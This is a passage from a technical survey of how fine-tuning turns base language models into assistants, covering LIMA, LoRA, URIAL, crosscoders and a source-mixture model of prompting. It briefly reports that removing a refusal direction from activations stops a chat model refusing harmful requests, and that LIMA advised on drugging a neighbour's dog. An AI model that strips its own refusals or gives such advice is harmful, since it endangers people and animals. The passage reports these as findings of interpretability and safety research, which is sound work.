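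A fine-tuned model answers a question where a base model would continue the document. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 2 and its chat version a problem about the total cost of several dozen pastries. The base model produced a workbook-like page with headings for the solution, an explanation and hints. It added up the three prices, ignored the quantities and got $203. The chat version, which had been through reinforcement learning as well as supervised fine-tuning, worked out the cost of each item and gave the correct total of $694.

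Keeping to the role of assistant over several turns takes a little more training. LIMA's 1,000 examples each had one request and one reply, and in ten test conversations the model failed to do what the user wanted in 15 of 42 turns. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 example conversations and repeated the fine-tuning from the start. The new version failed in only 1 of 46 turns, a large improvement, although ten conversations is a small test. When a user asked the original LIMA to turn an answer about time travel into a fictional essay, it mostly repeated the answer, while the new version wrote a story set in ancient Egypt.

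The model also learns to end its turn. To teach this, Zhou and colleagues put a new token after every message. They did not reuse the token that marks the end of a document in pretraining, because the model might already have learned other meanings for it.

Fine-tuning can teach a tool format in the same way. When a user asks about the weather in Oslo, a model with this training writes the name of a weather function and the word "Oslo" in a fixed layout. Software detects the layout, runs the function and adds the result to the conversation. LIMA hadn't learned such a format, so it could only describe how to buy the pizza.

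Refusing is harder to teach with a few examples. Thirteen of LIMA's training examples showed a full or partial refusal. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive requests, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, but when a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, it recommended an antihistamine and gave guidelines for using it.

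Learning to answer requests can make a model less likely to refuse harmful ones. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model on LIMA's examples raised its harm score from 3.84 to 4.63, while the official chat version scored 1.00. A model that treats every text as a request will also answer harmful requests unless its training includes enough refusals.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

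In LIMA, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost everything in pretraining and afterwards learns only a format for dealing with users. "Alignment" here means training a model to respond as its users want. If the hypothesis is right, a few examples should be enough to align a model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues sort the evidence for it into three groups, by whether the researchers used few examples, changed few weights or only wrote a prompt.

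#### Few examples

LIMA was fine-tuned on about 750,000 tokens. Three-quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the team wrote 200 of the rest in a uniform style. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated LIMA's reply as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The figure was 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning. LIMA also did better than a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

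More examples of the same kind did not help. When the team fine-tuned a smaller model on up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange answers, ChatGPT's scores for its replies stayed level. Training on more varied prompts and better-written replies did raise the scores. LIMA's replies improved during training even as its perplexity on held-out Stack Exchange text rose, which normally indicates overfitting. The team therefore chose the final checkpoint by reading replies to 50 prompts.

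These results support the hypothesis for general conversation, which is what the test measured. A judge who compares two pleasant, well-organised replies may not notice that one contains an error.

#### Few changed weights

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to them. A layer of a model stores its weights in matrices, and LoRA changes a matrix W to

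W_new = W + γAB

where A has d rows and r columns, B has r rows and k columns, and γ is a scaling factor. The number r is the rank, and it limits how complicated the change can be. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, give the example of a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 16. The adapter then has about 131,000 trainable numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in the matrix. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Tülu-v2-mix, a general collection of instructions and conversations, LoRA with a low rank matched full fine-tuning on chat quality, school mathematics and academic questions.

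#### Prompting alone

In a study that changed no weights, Lin and colleagues first measured how much a chat model's token choices differ from those of its base model. The chat model wrote a reply to each of 1,000 instructions. At every position in a reply, they gave the base model the same instruction and the reply so far, and checked where it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. For Llama 2 7B, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%.

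In each of three pairs of base and chat models, only 5–7% of the chat model's tokens fell outside the base model's top three choices. Two of the chat models had only supervised fine-tuning. The tokens outside the top three were mostly matters of style or safety, such as "However", "Thank", "Here" and "cannot". In an answer about dog breeds, the word "Chihuahua" and the facts about its size and weight were all the base model's first choice. The differences were largest at the start of a reply and shrank as it went on.

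URIAL is a fixed prompt with general instructions and three example exchanges in the style of a polished assistant. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or beat their fine-tuned versions on 1,000 instructions covering helpfulness, factuality, safety and three other qualities.

The token counts understate the change. At each position the base model receives everything the chat model has written so far, so it never has to start the answer or recover from its own mistakes. A few different tokens can also determine whether a reply is right. If 5% of the tokens differ in a 200-token reply, that is ten tokens, and a single wrong digit would make a calculation wrong.

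### The critics' case

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) used tasks with right and wrong answers to test the prediction that a few examples are enough. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on growing numbers of examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Scores kept rising with more data, roughly following a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where P is the score, D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted for each model and task.

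They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and compared it with copies trained on 1,000 examples of the task itself.

| | LIMA examples | Task examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, school mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| Preferred by GPT-4o, school mathematics | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Accuracy, multi-step questions | 21% | 36% |
| Preferred by GPT-4o, multi-step questions | 20% | 57% |

On mathematics, GPT-4o overwhelmingly preferred the replies of the model that was wrong far more often. This result weakens the original evidence for the hypothesis, because Zhou and colleagues relied on preferences of this kind.

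To find out what improved with more data, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors fell sharply after 100 examples and then levelled off, while reasoning and arithmetic errors continued to fall. They also report that the total number of mistakes tracked reasoning errors more closely than formatting errors. For mathematics, the r² values were 0.98 and 0.93, a small difference for a comparison of four checkpoints, so the error counts are better evidence.

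Chen and colleagues tried to separate style from substance inside the model. They call knowledge superficial if a model can acquire it by restyling its choice of tokens. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers h, and its output layer W computes Wh, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. They froze everything except W in the base model and trained W to reproduce the chat model's probabilities. This can change which tokens the model prefers, but not how it computes h. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B.

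| Model | Accuracy, school mathematics | Truthful and informative answers | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.7% | 34% | 3.84 |
| Base with new output layer | 14.0% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Chat version | 23.0% | 68% | 1.00 |

Changing the output layer recovered the whole gain in safety. It recovered 78% of the gain in truthfulness and 58% of the gain in mathematics, averaged over this model and a larger one. On the pastry problem, the base model with the new output layer set out the same steps as the chat version and priced each item correctly, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning depends on deeper changes.

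That conclusion relies on defining "superficial" as what one layer can do. A good prompt also leaves the weights unchanged, yet it changes h at every position because the model processes the prompt together with the question. By Chen and colleagues' standard, an improvement from three lines of instructions could count as deep.

### Measuring adaptation in bits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues put prompts, examples and weight changes on a single scale. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. The program may use a model's weights, which do not count towards its length:

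C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

Here T is the task, δ is the target score, θ is the set of weights and P is a program. A program that solved school mathematics problems without a model would have to contain all the necessary information about language and arithmetic. The information that the model contains about the task is C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), the length of the shortest program without the model minus the length of the shortest program with it. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks can be solved by a short program with a pretrained model but not without one.

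In the experiments, a program is a Python script plus whatever data it needs. It may contain a prompt, a set of examples for fine-tuning the model before it answers, or a finished LoRA adapter. Standard software libraries don't count toward the program's size. The model's own predictions compress the text in the program, so a token the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. This is the training loss in bits, so examples the model already predicts well add very little to the program's size.

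Without adaptation, the three pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems in GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. In translation from English to French, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Following instructions that can be checked automatically took a larger program, with scores peaking at slightly over 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

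Most of the 4,358 bits are code. The prompting script takes 3,704 bits and the script for training on examples takes 2,832, while the LoRA script, at 8,376 bits, is too long to fit. The code leaves at most about 1,500 bits, or less than 200 bytes, for the compressed examples. That is far too little to teach a model arithmetic, so the ability must already have been in the weights.

The three kinds of evidence for the hypothesis cover different program lengths. Prompts generally gave the best results among the shortest programs, while small training sets did best among those of medium length and adapters among the longest. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 151 kilobytes, and much longer programs barely improved on that.

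#### Before and after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models at different points in their training. On GSM8K, the best score that any program reached with Olmo 3 7B was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% with pretrained weights. Reaching 67.6% took a program of 5 million bits. On instruction following, the best score rose from 26.6% to 68.5%, which took 25 million bits. Pretraining made high scores possible, but a developer still had to supply a lot of information to reach them.

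After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made almost no difference. The best scores also rose, for SmolLM3 from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on instruction following. In this account, post-training mainly moves information about how to do the task from the program into the weights, so a plain request gets a result that previously required megabytes of examples.

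All the lengths are upper bounds, because no method can find the shortest possible program in general. Some of the bounds are very loose. SmolLM3 reached its best pretrained score on GSM8K with a program of 50 billion bits, which is roughly 16 bits for each of its 3 billion weights, or a complete copy of the fine-tuned model. The training data is only about 30 million bits, so a program that stored the data and repeated the training run could in principle produce the same weights and be less than a thousandth as long. The team also cannot estimate the complexity of a task without a model, so it cannot calculate how much information a model contains.

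The post-training data of both models included training examples for GSM8K and for the type of instruction in the test. One would expect a shorter program when the model has already trained on the task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge this and ran two more tasks to check for it.

The comparison covers reinforcement learning and mid-training as well as supervised fine-tuning, because post-training includes reinforcement learning and the pretrained checkpoints come from the end of the first training stage, before mid-training. Mid-training alone more than doubled Olmo 3 7B's mathematics score, so some of the drop in complexity probably happened during that stage. Nobody has yet measured how much of the rest is due to training on example replies.

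#### What the definition settles

The new definition answers some of the critics' objections. Raghavendra and colleagues found that scores keep rising with more examples, but reaching a higher score may only require a longer program. The jump from 14.7% to 46.5% with 1,000 mathematics examples does not prove that the model learned to reason either, since a few hundred bits of examples can produce a larger jump in a stronger model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tested Chen and colleagues' method of retraining the output layer and found that it gave neither short programs nor high scores. They see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what a single linear layer can extract.

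Measuring superficiality by program length makes the hypothesis vaguer, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not say how short a program must be for the adaptation to count as superficial. Supporters and critics can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the adaptation is superficial.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) instead distinguishes between training that makes a model's existing behaviours more likely and training that adds behaviours the model could not produce before. Fine-tuning can do either, because good enough demonstrations may teach the model behaviour it would never have produced by itself. Program length helps to separate the two cases only when the program is short. A gain from 200 bytes must come from abilities the model already had, whereas a gain that takes megabytes of examples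 could come from existing abilities or from new ones.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model some of what a few fine-tuning examples do not. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) fine-tuned the base model OLMo-2-1B on data that taught only the form of a worked solution. The model learned the form, and its reasoning then improved during reinforcement learning. This result comes from one small model, and larger ones may need even less help with the form.

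### Inside the network

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the internal workings of the base model Llama 3.1 8B with those of Meta's Instruct version, which went through all of Meta's post-training, and a version that others made with supervised fine-tuning alone. It examines where the models process facts and how they represent truth and refusal.

#### Facts

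To locate a fact, they used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They ran the model on the true statement and saved its activations. They then ran it on the false statement, replaced the activations at one layer and one token with the saved ones, and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" to "TRUE". A large shift means that this position carries information about the fact, and repeating the test for every layer and token gives a map of such positions.

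The maps of the base model and the fine-tuned version had correlations between 0.979 and 0.998 on seven sets of statements. For the Instruct version, the correlations were between 0.981 and 0.998. One of the seven sets used facts from the fine-tuning data and gave the same result.

These correlations somewhat overstate the similarity. Du and colleagues set values in the lower half of each map's range to zero, and positions that are zero on both maps raise the correlation. At single positions, the maps differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The maps also show only where a model uses a fact to judge a statement, and two models could store different content in the same place.

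A second test, which does compare the content, copied activations between the models. Copying from the base model into a post-trained model almost always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. The post-trained models could therefore still use the base model's representations of facts, but had also developed new ones that the base model could not use. This fits the finding that a model can learn new facts in fine-tuning mainly through its feed-forward layers, which need not change where the model processes facts.

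#### Truth and refusal

The average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones gives a direction that separates the two. This direction was nearly the same in the base model and both post-trained models. A classifier built from the base model's direction told true from false statements in the post-trained models about as well as one built from their own, with differences of less than four percentage points. Adding the base model's direction to the post-trained models' activations also flipped their answers just as effectively.

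The results for refusal were different. Du and colleagues calculated a refusal direction in the same way, from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. Removing this direction from a model's activations should stop the model from refusing, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests. The table shows how often the Instruct version refused with the direction from each model.

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
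|---|---|---|
| No change | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct version | 1% | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The direction from the base model had almost no effect, while the direction from supervised fine-tuning worked well. Two developers had trained these post-trained models separately on different data, so supervised fine-tuning apparently produces much of the mechanism found after full post-training.

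The base model already had part of this mechanism, however. It refused 21% of harmful requests before any fine-tuning. Adding its refusal direction to the model that had only supervised fine-tuning made that model refuse 85% of harmless requests, so Du and colleagues slightly overstate the result in concluding that the direction generally doesn't transfer to post-trained models. They counted a reply as a refusal only if it began with a phrase like "I can't", which would miss refusals worded differently.

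#### Features that only the chat model has

A crosscoder compares two models by learning a single dictionary of features that can rebuild the activations of both. Each feature is a pattern in the activations that ideally corresponds to one concept, and it has one vector for the base model and another for the chat model. A feature whose base vector is close to zero appears to exist only in the chat model.

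Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many such features are artefacts of the usual training method, which penalises long vectors. The penalty can shrink a feature's base-model vector to zero even when the concept is weakly present in the base model, or split one shared concept into separate features for the two models. When they applied this method to Gemma 2 2B, most features that seemed specific to the chat model failed a check for these errors. Another method, which keeps only the most active features in each batch, largely avoided the problem.

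The features that remained correspond closely to assistant behaviours. Several respond to different kinds of request that the model should refuse. One responds to false statements by the user, and others to requests for a summary or a particular length. Another responds to personal questions addressed to the model, with an activation of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?".

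About 40% of these features were active mainly on the tokens of the chat template, which mark the turns of a conversation. Minder and colleagues ran the chat model's upper layers on the base model's activations, except at the template tokens, where they used the chat model's own activations. The output was at least as close to the real chat model's as when they instead added the most chat-specific half of the features at every position, though a noticeable gap remained. Much of the information behind the chat model's assistant behavior is evidently in its activations at the template tokens.

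The models differed most at the beginning of a reply, as Lin and colleagues had found with token rankings. The KL divergence between the models' predictions was more than three times as high over the first few tokens as over the whole reply. The crosscoder's features accounted for 78% of the difference at the start and 59% overall. The difference they missed is mostly in the later text, where a model generates the substance of its answer.

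The crosscoder method cannot distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an existing one that has become active in new situations. The superficial alignment hypothesis is about that distinction, so the method does not settle whether the hypothesis is true. The main experiments also covered only the middle layer of a small model.

#### Where the changes are

Studies of other models find that most features survive fine-tuning, but differ on where the important changes occur. *DLM-Scope* (2026) examined Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Features learned from the base version also described the instruction-tuned version well at all but the deepest of the six layers tested. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise cites evidence that the final layers are critical for following instructions.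 But *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi et al., 2025), which fine-tuned more than 1,000 models, found that weight changes in the middle layers correlated most strongly with better scores.

The last layers turn the model's internal state into words, so a change of style should be most visible there, while better performance on mathematics or code may depend on earlier processing. Harada and colleagues found a correlation between changes in the middle layers and performance gains, but this does not show that those changes caused the gains.

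Fine-tuning for tools has no consistent effect of this kind. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) counted the features that respond to a single tool. Instruction tuning increased their number in a model with 1 billion weights, hardly changed it in one with 4 billion, and reduced it in the smallest, with 270 million. The counts depend on which dictionary of features is used, and they were poor predictors of whether researchers could steer the model's choice of tool.

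A model can preserve a representation without using it. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that some models, including Gemma 3 and OLMo 3 Think, had less information available after post-training at the position where they give their answer. On this evidence, the superficial alignment hypothesis holds for how a model represents a text but not for the model as a whole.

### How large the weight change is

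If fine-tuning mostly adjusts what pretraining has built, it should need a simpler change to the weights than continued pretraining does. Biderman and colleagues compared the two on Llama 2 7B. They used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages for continued pretraining. For instruction tuning, they used about 73 million tokens of programming questions with answers, or 103 million tokens of mathematics problems with solutions. In each case, they trained all the weights in some runs and used LoRA at ranks of 16, 64 and 256 in others. The table gives the best scores on a programming test and on GSM8K.

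| Training | LoRA, rank 256 | Full training |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining, code | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Continued pretraining, mathematics | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Instruction tuning, code | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Instruction tuning, mathematics | 63.4% | 64.2% |

In continued pretraining, LoRA performed worse than full fine-tuning at every rank, and the gap widened with more data. In instruction tuning, LoRA at rank 256 almost matched full fine-tuning. The lower ranks that most people use were enough for mathematics but not for code, where rank 16 reached only 35.8% after four passes over the data.

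Biderman and colleagues also calculated, for each weight matrix, the rank needed to capture 90% of the variation in the difference between the weights before and after full training. After 250 million tokens of continued pretraining on code, this rank was 10 to 100 times a typical LoRA rank, and it rose with more tokens. They did not repeat the analysis for instruction tuning, so it does not show that fine-tuning makes a simpler change than continued pretraining.

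The weight change from fine-tuning can have a high rank even if the model has learned little. Biderman and colleagues show that adding a little random noise to a weight matrix produces a similar pattern. A simple solution may also exist even when fine-tuning finds a complicated one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make a related point about research that compresses the change to one bit per weight. For SmolLM3, the compressed change is still 3 billion bits, a hundred times the size of their largest fine-tuning dataset.

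The two stages differ in the amount of data as well as its format. Even sixteen passes over the instruction data came to at most 1.6 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion for continued pretraining. In continued pretraining on code, results for different LoRA ranks differed clearly only after the first billion tokens. LoRA may therefore fall behind in either stage when there is a lot to learn.

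A newer result supports this reading. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) updated Gemma 3 1B with recent text and tested it on questions about the news. Small adapters did slightly worse than full training, but higher-rank ones matched or slightly exceeded it.

In the experiments of Biderman and colleagues, instruction tuning caused more forgetting than continued pretraining, even though it used a smaller dataset. Training all the weights on code lowered the average score on three tests of common sense and science to 54.5% with continued pretraining and 41.4% with instruction tuning. The averages were higher with LoRA, at 61.7% for continued pretraining (rank 256) and 50.9% for instruction tuning (rank 64). The instruction-tuned models trained on the same examples up to sixteen times, which probably explains part of their greater forgetting.

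## Why predicting documents does not by itself produce an assistant

Fine-tuning on a thousand example replies, or even a good prompt, can make a base model behave like an assistant. Without either, it often fails to answer questions at all. Training it longer on its pretraining documents would not fix this, because the text after a question in those documents is often not an answer.

### One question, many sources

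Take the question "What treats strep throat?" On an exam sheet, the next line is probably another question. On a forum, somebody may answer, ask how long the fever has lasted, or tell a story about their own child. In a leaflet for patients, an answer almost always follows. A model that receives only the question has to predict across all of these sources, so its probability for any continuation is a weighted average:

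P(continuation | prompt) = Σ P(source | prompt) × P(continuation | prompt, source)

The sum runs over every kind of source that could contain the prompt. Each term is the source's weight, which is the probability that the prompt came from that source, multiplied by the probability that the source would continue the prompt in this way.

The equation is a rule of probability that holds for any collection of text. It describes a model to the extent that the model's predictions match the frequencies in its training text. The model doesn't need to contain a list of sources or carry out the sum.

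The equation gives no extra weight to the source that would help the person asking. If half the places where a question occurs are exam sheets, a perfect predictor continues it as an exam sheet half the time. A larger model, or one trained longer on the same data, gets closer to that proportion and may just write a more convincing exam sheet.

Some invented numbers show how this works.

| Source | Weight | Chance of a direct answer | Product |
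|---|---|---|---|
| Exam sheet | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Forum | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Leaflet | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| All sources | 1.0 | | 0.32 |

The model answers directly 32% of the time. If 60% of those answers are right, about 19% of its outputs are correct answers. Further training can change how often it answers, how often its answers are right, or both.

| Further training | Direct answers | Answers that are right | Outputs that are correct answers |
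|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 60% | 19% |
| Continued pretraining on textbooks | 32% | 90% | 29% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 98% | 60% | 59% |
| Both | 98% | 90% | 88% |
| Continued pretraining on question-and-answer pages | 76% | 60% | 46% |

The model learns a good deal of medicine from the textbooks but still answers less than a third of the time. Fine-tuning triples the share of correct answers without adding any medical knowledge. These two rows match the common summary that continued pretraining supplies knowledge and fine-tuning supplies behaviour.

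In the last row, however, the new text consists of pages on which an answer follows each question. Training on it moves the source weights to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and the model then answers 76% of the time. The stage is still continued pretraining, with the loss on every token and no chat template, so the change comes from the data.

For simplicity, the table assumes that training on textbooks doesn't change the source weights and that answers are equally accurate in every source. Real textbooks contain exercises, so they could make an exam-like continuation more likely. Suppose also that accuracy varies by source, with answers right 60% of the time on exam sheets, 40% on forums and 70% in leaflets. Overall, 60% of the model's answers are still right before any further training. Moving the weights to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 now raises that figure to 69%, and 52% of all outputs are correct answers.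 Higher accuracy after training therefore doesn't prove that a model has gained knowledge, since this one has learned no new medical fact and has only become less likely to write like a forum.

### Changing the weights with a prompt

The source weights depend on the prompt, so a user can change them without any training. By Bayes' rule,

P(source | prompt) ∝ P(source) × P(prompt | source)

Suppose the user adds the heading "Questions patients often ask" above the question, and this heading is 20 times as likely in a leaflet as in either of the other sources. The leaflet's weight then rises from 0.20 to 0.83, and the chance of a direct answer rises from 32% to 78%.

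*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula to explain why a model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. It replaces sources with hidden "concepts" that determine how a document develops. In one example, the prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was", and GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. Each example in a prompt is evidence about the concept. If every example is three times as likely under the right concept as under a rival, four examples multiply the odds in favor of the right concept by 81.

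Such prompts are odd text, because a biography that gives Einstein's nationality normally goes on to his occupation, not to Gandhi. Xie and colleagues proved that a model still infers the right concept as the number of examples grows, provided each example adds more information than the unnatural joins between examples destroy. The proof assumes that the model has matched its pretraining text exactly and that a simple random process produced this text. In their experiments, larger models also learned better from examples than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, which the theory doesn't explain. The theory shows how a pure predictor could follow examples, but not that large models work this way. If they do, that would explain the success of the URIAL prompt, which contains three example exchanges.

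*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) gives more direct evidence that models can use information about sources. For the first 90% of pretraining, each document's web address appeared before its text. Putting wikipedia.org in front of a prompt then made toxic output several times less likely. An invented address, factquizmaster.com, raised accuracy on commonsense questions by 6 percentage points. That address contains no information about the answers, so it must have helped the model use what it had already learned. Ordinary pretraining usually leaves addresses out, so the model can infer the source only from the text.

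### What a base model already has

Fine-tuning could work by teaching a model which reply belongs to which request. If the model can already match replies to requests, fine-tuning could also work by making replies more probable in general. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* tested these possibilities separately.

The first test measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to the right reply to a request than to a good reply to some other request. The base model Llama 2 7B did so 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after fine-tuning on LIMA's examples. For an early OLMo model with 7 billion weights, the rate was 74.5% before fine-tuning and 74.3% after. Fine-tuning did not improve how well the models matched replies to requests, at least by this measure.

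The researchers then fine-tuned both models on LIMA's replies alone, leaving every request blank, so the training gave no information about which reply goes with which request. The resulting Llama model still won 43.3% of comparisons against one with ordinary instruction tuning, as scored by a judging model, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base model won 2.4%. Replacing the labels "user" and "assistant" in the template with "A" and "B" lowered the fine-tuned Llama model's win rate only slightly, to 41.8%. The OLMo model won 43.7%, and its developers had not deliberately put instruction data into its pretraining, so hidden instruction data is unlikely to explain the result.

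Even training on a single narrow task helped. A Llama model fine-tuned only on school mathematics problems won 23.7% of comparisons, and one fine-tuned on 571 poems won 22.9%. The model trained on poems replied in ordinary prose when asked how US states got their names. The exception was a model trained on 1,000 chess games, which won only 2.1% of comparisons and responded to almost every request with chess moves. The researchers suspect this happened because nearly all games open with one of a few moves, so the model learns to assign very high probability to a few ways of beginning an output.

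In another experiment, the researchers left the weights unchanged and wrote three rules that adjust the base model's probabilities as it writes. One gradually makes it more likely to stop, one makes it less likely to repeat tokens, and one shifts the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. With these rules, the base model won 24.4% of comparisons, and removing any one of them cut this to between 10% and 16%. The researchers considered only one of the paper's three sample replies a good answer, so the rules produce replies in the form of an answer more reliably than they produce good answers.

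In terms of the mixture, a base model can already predict a good reply within the kinds of text that contain one, but it assigns too little probability to those kinds of text. This also explains why such different kinds of fine-tuning work. Almost any training that makes the model less likely to produce exam sheets and forum pages makes it more likely to produce helpful replies.

### Base models that answer without fine-tuning

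If the data determine the source weights, some base models should answer questions before any fine-tuning, and some do. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 competition mathematics questions. Another model judged whether each output tried to answer the question or just continued the text, regardless of whether it was correct.

When the prompt contained only the question, the Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base tried least often, and the researchers call it "a nearly pure base model". The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the prompt began with a plain description of a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant solves it. The mixture formula predicts this increase, since the description identifies a source in which answers follow questions.

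For the Qwen models, adding a template did harm. The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question only | 38.2% |
| Qwen's own chat template | 26.5% |
| Four worked examples, then the question | 23.8% |
| Description of a user and an assistant | 0.0% |

Liu, Chen and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained on questions joined directly to their answers. The developers did use question-answer pairs from chat models in pretraining Qwen2.5-Math, but the format is a guess. If the guess is right, a bare question best signals the kind of text from which the model learned to answer, and any template makes the prompt look less like that text. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) likewise attributes Qwen2.5 base models' ability to follow instructions to the large amount of synthetic data in their pretraining. Neither study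 tested its explanation by training a model with and without such data.

The effect was visible earlier in phi-1.5, a base model. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports that it could follow simple instructions and hold a basic conversation, and tentatively credits the exercises with answers in the synthetic textbooks it was trained on. But the model typically did not stop properly and sometimes continued with text in the style of its training data. Textbook exercises can teach a model to follow a question with an answer, but in a textbook another exercise usually comes after the answer.

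Not all base models have moved in this direction. Ministral-3-8B-Base is newer than the Qwen2.5 models, yet it turned a request into a homework-help page. The term "base model" therefore describes which training stages a model has been through, but is a poor guide to how it will respond to a question.

### Instructions and chat tokens before fine-tuning

Many developers now include requests and replies in mid-training on purpose. In the final mid-training mix for Olmo 3, instruction data made up about 6% of the tokens and worked reasoning about 8%. Ettinger and colleagues tested an earlier version of this mix with and without both kinds of data, using 100 billion tokens per run. Including them raised the average score on their benchmarks for base models from 48.8 to 50.7. Mathematics improved most, from 43.1 to 48.7, and every other type of task improved by between one and three points.

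Text that resembles post-training data can evidently improve a base model's abilities as well as its readiness to answer, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Ettinger and colleagues ran this comparison before removing benchmark questions from the mix, and later found many of those questions in Flan, the larger of their two instruction sets. Some of the improvement may therefore come from leaked test material. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the instructions from that of the worked reasoning.

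The same team tested instruction formats by training on one instruction set with special tokens, without them, and with a template made of ordinary text.

| Format of the instruction data | GSM8K | CruxEval |
|---|---|---|
| No template | 49.43 | 32.89 |
| Template in ordinary text | 46.02 | 29.65 |
| Template with special tokens | 0 | 18.91 |

CruxEval tests reasoning about short programs. After training with the special tokens, the model kept including them in its outputs, so the scoring software could no longer find the answers. The score of 0 is mostly due to this parsing failure and does not mean that the model had lost the ability to do arithmetic. Because the template in ordinary text did little damage, Ettinger and colleagues attribute the drop to tokens that had never occurred in pretraining. They decided to separate the messages with blank lines and leave the special tokens for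 fine-tuning. The instructions then look like any other document in which a reply follows a request.

Preferred Networks, a Japanese company, avoided the problem of unfamiliar tokens by including the special separator token from its post-training chat template in the pretraining data. According to its *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025), the token appeared there in question-answer data and in tasks with labelled inputs and outputs. The company reports that this gave the model some chat ability before post-training, but gives no score to show how much.

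Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the opposite choice to Olmo 3's. Poolside introduced special tokens for the assistant's turns, reasoning and tool calls during the mid-training of two coding models, with 33.4 billion and 225.8 billion weights. The embeddings for these tokens still had their random starting values. The smaller model trained without trouble, but in the larger one the mismatch between these embeddings and the trained ones caused sudden jumps in the gradient and left some parts of the network unused.

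To solve this, Poolside first set each new token's entry to the average of the entries for the pieces that spell it. For example, the marker that opens a block of reasoning started as the average of "<th", "ink" and ">". Poolside then trained only the embedding and output layers for 100 steps before unfreezing the rest of the network. This gave the most stable training and the fewest badly formatted tool calls.

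The two developers use the checkpoint from mid-training differently. Ettinger and colleagues released theirs as a base model after a further stage for long documents, and tested it with software that expects plain text. Poolside saved its base model before mid-training, which it counts as the first part of post-training. Its mid-trained models go straight on to more training in the same template, where producing the markers is correct.

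Poolside also uses different data for mid-training. Its mix is about 60 billion tokens of instruction data covering chat, reasoning and coding, whereas Olmo 3's was mostly web pages, papers, code, mathematics and question-answer text. Judged by its data, Poolside's stage is closer to supervised fine-tuning than to what most developers call mid-training.

### From sources to characters

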